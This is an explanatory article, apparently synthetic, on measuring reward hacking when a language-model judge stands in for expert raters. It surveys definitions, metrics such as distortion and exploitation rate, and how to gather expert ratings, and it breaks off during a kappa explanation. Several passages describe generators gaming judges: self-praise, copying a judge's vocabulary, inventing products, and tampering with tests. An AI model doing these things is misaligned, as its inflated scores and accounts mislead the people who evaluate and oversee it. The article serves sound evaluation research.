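# Measuring reward hacking when an AI judge replaces human expert ratings

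## What happens when an AI judge takes the place of experts

Reward hacking happens when a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Developers now often give a language model a written list of criteria and have it grade other models' essays, medical answers or research summaries, work that experts used to do. They use the grades to compare models and to improve a model's output, and the second use makes reward hacking possible.

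*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a small case of reward hacking. One copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote college application essays five times on the advice of a second copy, which also scored each draft. The second copy's scores rose, but people using the same scoring guide saw little lasting improvement, and their ratings fell at the last revision.

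The *judge* is the copy of the language model that scores outputs by a written rubric, and the *generator* is the copy that writes them. Papers also call the judge an evaluator or verifier, and the generator an author or policy. *Expert ratings* are scores from qualified people, which are treated as correct and which the judge should reproduce.

### Rubrics, and the price of an expert

A *rubric* is a written scoring guide, and each item in it is a *criterion*. Some rubrics use a scale, such as 1 to 10 for style, but developers more often train with rubrics made of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is their combined weight divided by the total weight of all criteria. If a medical question has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the judge accepts the first and last, the answer scores 0.7. Criteria range from exact, such as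 mentioning a specific drug interaction, to loose, such as being "well-organized".

An AI judge can evaluate a finished model or provide the training signal for one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that both uses require much the same kind of tool, yet the researchers who work on them seldom cite each other and have repeated each other's mistakes.

AI judges replace experts mainly because experts are slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked practitioners to compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks required about 2,000 expert hours per model tested. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labels at up to $500 an hour. *The Human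 Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study by Croxford and colleagues in which an AI judge cut evaluation time by 96%.

Training greatly increases the number of answers to score. In the medical runs that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the generator went through 12,519 prompts five times, producing several answers to each prompt on every pass. No panel of doctors could keep up. Price also affects which AI judge developers choose. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against a cheap judge and used a stronger one, which cost twenty times as much, only for periodic checks.

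An AI judge can look like a safe replacement for experts. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading. Agreement is less consistent elsewhere. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

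*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* describes a common practice in which developers compare the judge with experts on a convenient sample, find the agreement good enough, and then use the judge alone. The sample contains a model's ordinary outputs. Optimizing a generator for high ratings from the judge changes its outputs, so the agreement measured on the sample may no longer apply.

### The proxy and the true objective

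This worry predates language-model judges. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described reward hacking as a case where a designer's written objective has a clever, easy solution that satisfies it literally but defeats its purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of cleaning. But a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law.

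Here, the amount of bleach used is a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the *true objective*, a clean office. Amodei and colleagues also explained that designers settle for proxies because the true objective might be how happy a user would be after examining the result closely for a few hours, and nobody can spend those hours on every training example. The same problem arises when an AI judge's score is the proxy and an expert's rating is the true objective.

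Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let π and π′ be two policies, meaning two ways for a system to behave; for a generator, they could be the model before and after some training. Let J₁ be the average reward that a policy earns under the proxy, and J₂ the average reward it earns under the true objective. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies for which

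$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

This means the system can move from π to π′ and score higher on the proxy but lower on what matters. The example is again a robot, this time cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, none of the robot's choices can raise the proxy score while making the owner worse off, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, but small changes in what it omits can make it hackable.

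This definition of "unhackable" is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose at random among its actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant. By that standard, practically every judge is hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour would raise the judge's score while lowering the experts' ratings. This does not establish whether a given generator has made such a change.

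*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tries to define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what people mean by the term. The definition starts from a base policy, which is how the system behaves before it is optimised. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which rules out scores that never tracked the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

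Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do in the essay study. If expert ratings stay level while the judge's score climbs, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking, because nothing has got worse. Pan and colleagues would, because they count any significant divergence between the judge's scores and the human ones. The wider definition is more useful for deciding whether to believe a rising score, because a score that rises without any gain experts can find is already wrong.

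### Three forms of optimisation pressure

All these definitions involve something that pushes outputs towards a high score. With an AI judge, this *optimisation pressure* is anything that selects outputs for the judge's score. It has three common forms.

The essay study uses **repeated revision**. The judge scores a draft and writes comments, the generator uses them to rewrite the draft, and the new draft goes back to the judge. The model's parameters don't change, so all the optimization pressure comes through the conversation, where the judge explains what would earn a higher score.

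In **best-of-n sampling**, the generator writes n separate answers to the same prompt without any advice, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to improve GPT-5's results this way, with four samples and GPT-5 as the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used up to 60,000 samples in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A larger n raises the chance that some answer is excellent, but also the chance that some answer has a flaw the judge overlooks.

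**Reinforcement learning** changes the generator itself. In each step of a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the generator writes a group of answers to one prompt (sixteen in the experiments of Yang and colleagues), and the judge scores each answer against the rubric. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the generator's parameters to make answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The first answer then gets a normalized score of about +1.4, the last gets about −1.4, and the middle two get 0. If the first answer reached 0.9 only because the judge wrongly credited it with meeting a criterion, training reinforces it just as strongly. The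 next step starts from the altered generator, so a habit that earns undeserved credit can build up over hundreds of steps. Best-of-n leaves the generator unchanged and, as Gao and colleagues observe, searches close to what the model would have written anyway.

### Random error, constant bias and reward hacking

Every judge makes mistakes, but mistakes alone don't mean the judge has been hacked. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the judge's score as the sum of the output's true quality, a bias that depends on features of the output, and random noise. The bias and the noise behave differently when outputs are optimised for the score.

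Noise makes a judge score some outputs too high and others too low. Across an unselected batch, these errors roughly cancel. But the top scorer out of many tends to have a lucky error, so its score overstates its quality. Gao and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a simple case in which quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. Under these assumptions, expected quality always rises with the score, so noise can exaggerate an improvement but cannot turn it into a decline. When Gao and colleagues saw their measure of true quality rise and then fall as the proxy score kept rising, they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or something besides noise was involved. If the noise is new each time an output is scored,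 a simple remedy for the overstatement is to score the chosen output again.

A constant bias does even less harm. If a judge gives every essay one point too many, a revision that lifts an essay from a true 6 to a true 7 raises its score from 7 to 8, so the measured improvement is correct even though both scores are wrong. Such a bias doesn't influence the generator either, because it leaves the ranking in best-of-n unchanged and disappears in a GRPO step when the group's average is subtracted. Yang and colleagues rely on this to interpret their training runs. A fixed bias moves a whole curve up or down, so it cannot make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

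Few real biases are constant in that sense. A judge that overrates self-praise adds points only to answers that contain it. As long as self-praise is rare, the average error is small, and a check against experts may well miss it. Optimisation favours answers with self-praise, so the generator produces more and more of them, and the average error grows although the judge has not changed. This growth is reward hacking, which Wang and colleagues define as the bias term increasing over training while true quality stays flat or falls.

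The researchers also induced reward hacking deliberately. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on an ordinary AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: certain words, a certain layout, a phrase of blessing, or self-praise. Each of the four features was used in one run on general instructions and one on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus between training steps 68 and 478. After that, the total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus levelled off or dropped. In the other two runs, the model never exploited the bonus, so a biased judge did not always lead to reward hacking. The reference score for quality also came from an AI judge, so the experiment shows how a known bias grows but cannot settle how experts would have rated the answers.

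The same caution applies to any comparison of two curves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test would fail if the stronger judge's errors shifted as the generator changed, so they also looked at which criteria the weaker judge had wrongly credited.

### Work without an answer key

An AI judge is most tempting for tasks that can't be graded automatically. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run a set of tests. Open-ended medical questions allow no such check. A response may be accurate but incomplete, or thorough but irrelevant, and Mahmoud and colleagues list factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning among the criteria a grader must weigh together. Essays, legal memos and research plans are no easier to grade.

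The term "reward hacking" also covers a different problem, which arises mostly in coding. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, mentions a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on frontier models that exploited the test infrastructure or the visible test cases instead of doing the task. When a model interferes with the system that produces its score, researchers call this *reward tampering*. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the boundary somewhat imprecise in theory. The difference matters a lot for measurement, because an engineer who suspects tampering can inspect the test files and the log of what the model did. An overrated essay leaves no such trace. The judge ran as intended and the rubric is intact, so the mistake is discovered only when a qualified person reads and rates the essay.

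## Turning reward hacking into a number

Suppose a developer has saved outputs from a generator before and after optimisation, and the judge and a group of experts have scored all of them on the same scale. Let $J_t$ be the judge's mean score for the outputs from step $t$, and let $H_t$ be the experts' mean rating of the same outputs. A step may be a round of revision or a stage of training, and step 0 comes before any optimisation. The developer can compute several measures of reward hacking from these averages, but the choice of measure can change the conclusion about a run.

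### The gap and the distortion

The *gap* is the judge's mean score minus the experts' mean rating:

$$\text{gap}_t = J_t - H_t.$$

A gap of 2 means that the judge rates the outputs two points higher than experts do. Anyone about to publish the judge's score needs this number, and it takes only one batch of outputs to calculate. But it includes both the effect of optimisation and any error the judge had before optimisation.

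In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. In place of expert ratings, Zhou checked the answers against a key that the judge never saw. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers but only 20% were correct, a gap of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the judge already accepted 72% of the answers when 21% were correct, so about 0.51 of the final gap was there from the start.

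The *distortion* removes this starting error by comparing gains instead of levels:

$$\text{distortion}_t = (J_t - J_0) - (H_t - H_0).$$

The first bracket is the improvement according to the judge, and the second is the improvement according to the experts. The result equals the final gap minus the starting gap. In Zhou's run it is (0.94 − 0.72) − (0.20 − 0.21), or 0.23, which is less than a third of the headline figure. This is still a serious failure, because the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy did not improve.

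Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests reporting this difference to separate a judge's initial miscalibration from what optimisation adds. Wahi also points out that an exploit can be present from the beginning. If a generator learned to flatter AI judges in an earlier training run, its first drafts will already have undeserved points, and calculating the distortion subtracts those points along with the judge's harmless errors. A large starting gap therefore needs its own explanation, even when the distortion is small.

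Both measures also depend on how the judge uses the scale. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares an AI judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contains code recovered from compiled software and a version that a language model had tidied. The judge and the human mostly agreed about which version was better, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. One rater and 20 pairs are not much evidence, and the human may have been the one who was wrong. Still, if a judge stretched the scale this much, a real improvement of one point would appear as 2.8 points, a distortion of 1.8 even though the generator had exploited nothing.

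Wahi wants the judge's scores and the experts' quality scores reported separately, whatever else a study calculates from them, because the same distortion can describe different outcomes. A distortion of 1 could mean that the judge's score rose by 1 while the experts' score stayed level, that the two scores rose by 3 and 2, or that the judge's score stayed level while the experts' score fell by 1.

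### Tests that use only the direction of change

A stricter test ignores the size of the changes. It detects reward hacking between an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$ only if

$$J_t > J_s \quad \text{and} \quad H_t < H_s.$$

The strict test requires the judge's mean score to rise while the experts' mean rating falls. Neither a constant bias nor a uniformly stretched scale can produce this result, because neither changes the direction in which scores move. However, the test misses any exploitation that leaves quality unchanged. It would not flag a production system Wahi mentions, in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

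Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, extends the idea to every combination of directions. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a generator against a reward model that has itself learned from people's preferences. Abahana used small generators, about the size of GPT-2, and compared saved versions of each one, known as checkpoints. For every pair of successive checkpoints, the study records whether the learned reward and an outside score went up or down:

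| Learned reward | Outside score | Abahana's label |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | stable alignment |
| rises | falls | reward hacking |
| falls | falls | optimisation collapse |
| falls | rises | proxy under-alignment |
| no change | no change | conservative stagnation |
| only one of the two changes | | mixed or ambiguous |

The outside scores came from two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, that rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. No human rated the answers. The label depends on the Anthropic judge's scores. A separate label, "evaluator gaming", marks cases where the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

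In one case of reward hacking, a user asked about tax software. The earlier checkpoint named the real products H&R Block and TurboTax, but the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose slightly, while the two outside scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

Abahana applied the labels to averages over all prompts and to each prompt separately. In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no reward hacking although some individual prompts did. The highest rate was 37 of 256 prompt-level comparisons, or 14%, in a setting with no penalty for drifting from the original model. A developer who looks only at averages can miss prompts where the answers got worse.

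But the prompt-level counts also contain a lot of noise. Across all settings, Abahana counted 127 cases of reward hacking and 122 of the reverse, where the learned reward fell and the outside score rose. Random variation in both scores would also produce about equal counts. Each judge scored each answer only once, so this noise can't be subtracted. Even the worst setting had only 37 cases of reward hacking against 30 of the reverse. Any report of such a count should include the reverse count.

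The results also depend on how large a difference must be to count as a change. By default, Abahana counts practically any nonzero difference. Raising the minimum to 0.1 reduces the number of hacking cases from four to zero among the 31 averaged comparisons, but only from 127 to 105 at the prompt level, because averages over many prompts move by small amounts. The two outside judges also disagreed about the direction of 14 of the 31 averages, so the choice of primary judge could change those labels.

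Another problem is that the "mixed or ambiguous" class, which contains 724 of the 1,920 prompt-level comparisons, includes every case where the learned reward rose and the outside score stayed the same. Under Pan and colleagues' wider definition, this pattern would count as reward hacking if it lasted.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, track the correlation between judge scores and human scores instead. When they trained models to write summaries against a fixed GPT-4 judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. A fall like this means the judge has become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. But correlation stays the same if the judge overrates every output by the same amount, even as that amount grows. It can also fall without reward hacking if the outputs become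 so similar in quality that there is little left to rank.

### Measures for yes-or-no judgments

When a judge only accepts or rejects, the gap has a simple structure. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers it accepts, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. Zhou writes the gap as

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}.$$

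The gap rises when the judge accepts wrong answers and falls when it rejects correct ones. A poor judge that makes both kinds of mistake can therefore have a gap near zero, so it helps to look at the false-positive rate separately.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, turns the growth of that rate into a *fooled fraction*:

$$h_t = \frac{\text{FPR}_t - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

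The denominator is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected at the start, which is the most the false-positive rate can rise. A fooled fraction of 0 means the judge is no easier to fool than before training, and 1 means it now accepts every wrong answer. In Zhou's run, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 during training. The fooled fraction is (0.91 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.74, so the rate rose by about three quarters of the maximum possible.

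Wang studied why some judges are easier to exploit than others, using judges that gave a confidence score for whether an answer was correct. Before training, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of correct answers, then kept it fixed. This makes the fooled fraction useful for comparing judges that initially differ in leniency.

The fooled fraction does not account for how many answers are wrong. If a generator halved its errors but made the remaining ones more persuasive, the fooled fraction would rise even though users were better off. The fraction is also unstable when the judge is initially very lenient. If the false-positive rate starts at 0.90, an increase of 0.05 gives a fooled fraction of 0.5.

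Rubrics with many yes-or-no criteria allow a more detailed measure. Mahmoud and colleagues observe that a rising score during training usually combines real improvement with exploitation, and they separate the two by looking at criteria that the generator has only just begun to satisfy. For each criterion, let $N_t$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $R_t$ be 1 if a more reliable reference rejects that credit. With $w$ as the criterion's weight in the rubric, the *exploitation rate* is

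$$\text{exploitation rate}_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,R_t}{\sum w\,N_t},$$

where the sums run over all criteria and prompts. It is the weighted share of new credits that the reference rejects.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three strong AI models as the reference and counted a rejection only if all three agreed. Suppose an answer gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. If the panel accepts the first, rejects the second and splits over the third, the exploitation rate is 3/10. Under a majority vote, it might have been 5/10. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, although all three models could still share a mistake and reject a credit that an expert would grant.

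A developer can use the exploitation rate to trace a problem to particular criteria, which is impossible with an average score. But the rate excludes undeserved credits that the generator had from the start, and it does not show how many credits are involved. A rate of 50% might be based on four new credits or four thousand. The rate can also be well above zero without any exploitation, because an inconsistent judge will sometimes credit a criterion that it rejected last time. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also plot the change in the rate since the first checkpoint, and use it to follow training runs that no group of experts could rate in full.

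These measures count different events, so their percentages should not go into one table as if they were rates of the same thing. Ulurmak and Kurban make this point about reward hacking in general, and ask researchers to state the unit they counted, the number of independent runs, and the rule they used to decide whether an exploit had occurred.

### Onset and plateau

Any of these quantities can be plotted over a training run, and two features of the curve are often of interest. The *onset* is the first step at which the curve passes a chosen threshold, and the *plateau* is the level at which it settles. Wang calculated the fooled fraction in windows of five training steps and defined onset as the first time it reached 0.5 in two windows in a row, so that a single chance spike would not count. Wang defined the plateau as the average over steps 101 to 150.

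Measuring the plateau requires choosing a window, but the onset depends much more on the experimenter's choices. Wang trained two generators, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against the same judge. With a threshold of 0.5, the estimated onset was step 192 for the smaller generator and step 90 for the larger, which suggests that the larger one learned to fool the judge about twice as fast. With a threshold of 0.3, the onsets were nearly the same, at steps 49 and 45.

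The plateaus explain the discrepancy. They were about 0.37 and 0.41, so a run could reach 0.5 only by fluctuating above its usual level. Whether a run crosses a threshold just above its plateau depends mostly on luck. Three of the smaller generator's four runs never reached 0.5 while Wang was recording, and the estimate of 192 comes from a statistical model that allows for unfinished runs.

One way to handle the choice of threshold is to try many. In their runs with a planted bias, Wang and colleagues counted hacking as having started only when the average gap between the biased and ordinary scores was large enough and enough of the top-scoring answers had the planted feature. They tried three thresholds for the gap and four for the share of answers, which gave 12 onsets, and reported the most frequent, the earliest and the latest.

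In one run on health questions, the 12 onsets fell between steps 91 and 95. In a run where the bias favoured a certain layout, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the generator adopted the layout too gradually for any single step to mark the beginning. Reporting an onset without the range could suggest a sudden change that didn't happen.

### An invented example

The following figures are fictional. A developer asks an older and a newer model to revise essays against the same judge, and experts rate the first and last drafts on the same scale from 1 to 10.

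| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first to last draft | 6.0 → 8.2 | 6.2 → 8.0 |
| Experts, first to last draft | 6.1 → 5.8 | 5.4 → 6.4 |
| Starting gap | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Final gap | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Distortion | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Strict test | reward hacking | no reward hacking |
| Abahana's label | reward hacking | stable alignment |

The experts' ratings show that the older model made its essays a little worse. Someone who had only the judge's scores would conclude that both models improve their essays by about two points, the older one slightly more.

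The final gap falls by a third, from 2.4 to 1.6, while distortion falls by about two thirds, from 2.5 to 0.8. The two measures differ because the judge overrated the newer model's first drafts by 0.8, which accounts for half of that model's final gap. Distortion gives a better idea of what revision did, but the judge's final score for the newer model is still 1.6 points too high, and anyone who publishes it will mislead people.

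The judge's score for the newer model rose by 1.8 points, but the experts' score rose by only 1.0, so 44% of the improvement measured by the judge is missing from the experts' ratings. The model still passes the strict test. Abahana's label, "stable alignment", sounds even more reassuring, but it means only that both scores went up.

The strict test is also fragile. Its result for the older model depends on a drop of 0.3 in the experts' average rating, which could easily be due to chance if there were few essays. If the average had instead risen from 6.1 to 6.2, the test would have found nothing, while the distortion would have changed only from 2.5 to 2.1.

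### When the outputs really do improve

Whether the newer model is reward hacking depends on the definition. It isn't under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires true quality to stay flat or fall. That is a reasonable conclusion, because the experts rated the revised essays a full point higher, so a user who wanted better essays got them. The extra 0.8 might not come from exploitation either. If the judge stretches the scale, so that one point of real improvement adds 1.8 points to its score, an honest revision would produce exactly the newer model's figures. Stretching can't explain the older model's figures, because a judge that only stretched the scale would have lowered its score when the essays got worse.

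The argument for counting some improvements as reward hacking is that a revision can improve the work and exploit the judge at the same time. For example, a model can correct two errors and add a paragraph of empty praise for its own argument. The corrections raise both the human and judge scores, but the praise raises only the judge's. A strict test that requires quality to fall would miss this as long as the corrections outweigh any harm from the praise. Akter and colleagues define proxy gaming as systematic increases in the judge's score without corresponding increases in the human score, which can include the part of the judge's increase that the human score doesn't match. The strict test would also become less useful as generators improve, because a capable generator can exploit a judge and still produce better work than it started with.

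The averages in the table don't show which explanation is right. To find out, the developer could have the judge and the experts score ordinary essays of very different quality. If the judge's scores are again spread 1.8 times as widely as the experts', stretching is a sufficient explanation. If they aren't, the next step is to look for features that the judge rewards and the experts do not. Until then, it is safest to report the 0.8 as distortion and leave open whether it is reward hacking.

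### The ceiling of the scale

A score on a 1-to-10 scale cannot go above 10, which limits how much distortion can appear. Take a third fictional model whose first drafts get 9.2 from the judge and 7.4 from experts. Revision raises the judge's score to 10 and leaves the experts' rating unchanged. The distortion is 0.8, the same as for the newer model above, but the judge has now given every essay full marks. If later revisions made the essays worse, the strict test would not detect this when comparing one draft with the next, because the judge's score could no longer rise.

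Even when the average is 8.2, many essays may already have the maximum score of 10. This makes it risky to compare model generations. Newer models tend to start with higher scores, so they may show less distortion only because their scores have less room to rise. Reporting how many outputs received the top score reveals the problem, and harder tasks can reduce it.

Yes-or-no judgments have a similar limit. Zhou shows from the formula for the gap that the gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, $1-a$. When Zhou's model answered without reasoning, it was wrong about 79% of the time and the gap reached 0.74. When it could reason, on a different set of problems, it was wrong 16% of the time and the gap was 0.09. A small gap in an accurate model is therefore weak evidence that the judge is hard to fool. The fooled fraction adjusts for the judge's starting point but still has a maximum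 of 1. One of Wang's comparisons began from a plateau of 0.965, which left almost no room for another judge to do worse.

Wahi derives a different limit from how far the generator has moved. Let $d$ be the KL divergence between the generator's original and current behaviour, a standard measure of how much its output probabilities have shifted, and let $M$ be the width of the range that the judge's errors can cover. Then

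$$|\text{distortion}_t| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1 and errors with a range of 1, a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a distortion of no more than 0.1. In the runs for which Wang compared divergence at onset, it was between 5 and 16. That is too high for the guarantee to be useful, because the formula then allows a distortion larger than the whole scale. Limiting divergence during training may still help, but it cannot replace expert ratings.

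### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the decision it has to inform, and each one needs some further information beside it:

| Question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge's current score be published as it stands? | final gap | the experts' mean rating |
| How much error did optimisation add? | distortion | all four averages, and the share of top scores |
| Did optimisation make the outputs worse? | strict test | the smallest change that counts, and the uncertainty in the expert ratings |
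| On which prompts did it go wrong? | direction labels for each prompt | the count of reverse cases |
| Which criteria does the judge credit wrongly? | exploitation rate | the number of new credits, and who or what served as the reference |
| Which of several accept-or-reject judges became easier to fool? | fooled fraction | the starting false-positive rate and the share of correct answers |
| When should training have stopped? | onset, measured against expert ratings | the range of onsets under other thresholds, and the plateau |

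## Collecting expert ratings and checking the judge against them

All of these measures depend on the experts' mean rating, so a careless rating study can suggest a false distortion or hide a real one. For example, experts who know which essays are revisions may expect them to be better and score them higher. The experts' average would then rise along with the judge's, and the distortion would look smaller than it is.

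### Choosing the experts

An expert is someone whose training or job already involves deciding whether this kind of work is good. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial questions, used 182 professionals. Those working on legal questions needed a law degree, and those working on financial questions needed a master's degree, a CFA (the main qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. Everyone had to pass a CV check and a qualification test, and worked only on topics they knew.

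Non-experts cost less but can make a judge look better than it is. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. Where people had rated on a scale, every model's ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the result.

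Raters' seniority may matter too. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, and a group of 45, mostly attending physicians, graded the same answers. Across 82,500 matched decisions, the groups' agreement was substantial but uneven. A developer who uses junior raters can have senior ones grade a small part of the sample as a check.

### One rubric for the experts and the judge

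The experts and the judge need the same rubric, instructions and examples of scored work. Otherwise their scores may differ only because their instructions differ. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore prompted the models with the instructions written for human raters wherever they could find them.

Small scoring rules can affect whether experts and the judge appear to agree. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of it for Japan and reprints HealthBench's instructions to the judge. Under these instructions, an answer doesn't need to include every example that a criterion lists after "such as". Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points, and the judge must mark these as met when the fault is present. A physician who didn't know this second rule might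 mark "Is overly verbose" as met for a concise answer, meaning that the answer had passed. The physician and the judge would then appear to disagree although both thought the answer was short enough.

Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria that test one thing each, that most readers would apply the same way, and that contain all the information a rater needs. For example, "Gives 30 days as the filing deadline" is better than "Gives the correct filing deadline", because the second makes every rater look up the deadline, and some will get it wrong.

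### A trial round

Before the study, a few raters should score a small set of outputs and discuss every disagreement. They can then rewrite the criteria that they understood differently. The wording should then stay fixed, and the judge must receive the same final version. Hisada and colleagues wrote their guidelines after trials on a few illustrative cases, which they left out of the finished benchmark. If trial cases stay in the sample, agreement will look too high, because the raters have already discussed them.

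Reading a rubric closely also uncovers plain mistakes. Over a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first aid, and one rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for it.

High agreement between experts and a judge doesn't rule out mistakes in the rubric. In a chest-pain case from Brazil, the machine-translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers written for a Japanese user met that criterion. When the criterion named 119, the number for an ambulance in Japan, 48 of the 54 met it. Experts and a judge who applied the translated rubric literally would have agreed perfectly, but they would have withheld the 9 points from those 48 answers for giving the correct number.

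### Hiding the origin and order of outputs

Raters should not know which model wrote an output, whether it is a first draft or a revision, or what score the judge gave it. Besides deleting labels, someone has to remove any sentence in the output that gives this away, such as "Here is the improved version" at the start of a revision. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hid from their raters whether an answer came from a model before or after training.

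Experts should see outputs from all stages in random order. If they rate every first draft in the first week and every final draft in the second, a change in their mood or standards will look like a change in quality. Shuffling spreads these effects over all stages. Li, Zhao and colleagues shuffled their items in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) to reduce fatigue and anchoring, the tendency to score one item by comparison with the last.

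No rater should see two versions of the same piece. Someone who reads both drafts of an essay can often guess which came later, and may notice an error in the second only because the first made it obvious. Wen and colleagues never showed a rater the same question twice, because people might judge it better the second time.

Under this rule, different people rate the first and last drafts of each essay. If the stricter raters happened to receive more of the last drafts, the essays would seem to get worse. Giving every rater equal numbers of first and last drafts, from different essays, removes most of this problem.

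### Several raters for each output

One rater's score depends on the quality of the output and on that person's taste and attention that day. Averaging several independent scores reduces the random error. If the raters' errors are unrelated and equally large, the average of four scores has half the typical error of a single score.

With two raters per answer, a study can measure disagreement but can't settle it by majority. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians. In 94.1% of cases, two physicians had graded the answer, so any disagreement was a tie. Hisada and colleagues also used two physicians per case, but a group that included physicians then decided the disputed items. Raters need to work alone until they have submitted their scores, and the study should keep those original scores, because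 agreement calculated after a discussion doesn't measure how consistently people apply the rubric.

### Measuring how well experts agree

The simplest statistic is the share of decisions on which two raters agree. It can mislead, because two people who mark almost everything as met will agree most of the time even if they don't read the answers. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

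Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

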